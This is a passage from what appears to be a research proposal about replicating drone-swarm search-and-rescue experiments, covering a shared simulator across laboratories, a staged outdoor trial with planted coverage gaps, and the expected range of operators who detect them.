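No single laboratory is likely to train and test 750 people, but ten laboratories could each take 75. They would need the same simulator. Every project Barca reviewed had built its own interface, and he recommends a common open-source one. Hunt and colleagues recorded their clips in a simulator called HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm), and something similar could be a starting point if it could run all three arrangements and log every check. The laboratories should release the simulator with its faults, payments and logging rules, because changing any of these could change the result, even with the same drones.

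The researchers should then repeat part of the experiment outdoors. Barca notes that most methods for working with swarms have been tested only in simulation or with a few robots. A volunteer could lie on the hillside as the missing walker while real drones search for him and leave a planned gap in their coverage. A safety officer would see the true coverage throughout and could stop the exercise. The search would have to be staged, since nobody should plant a fault in a search for someone who is actually lost.

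Perhaps 20 trained operators could take part. If the simulator study had found that half of such operators detect the first gap, between six and 14 of the 20 should detect the one on the hillside, allowing for chance. A count outside that range would suggest that the simulator lacked something important, such as wind that scatters the drones or a rescue team asking over the radio where to go.
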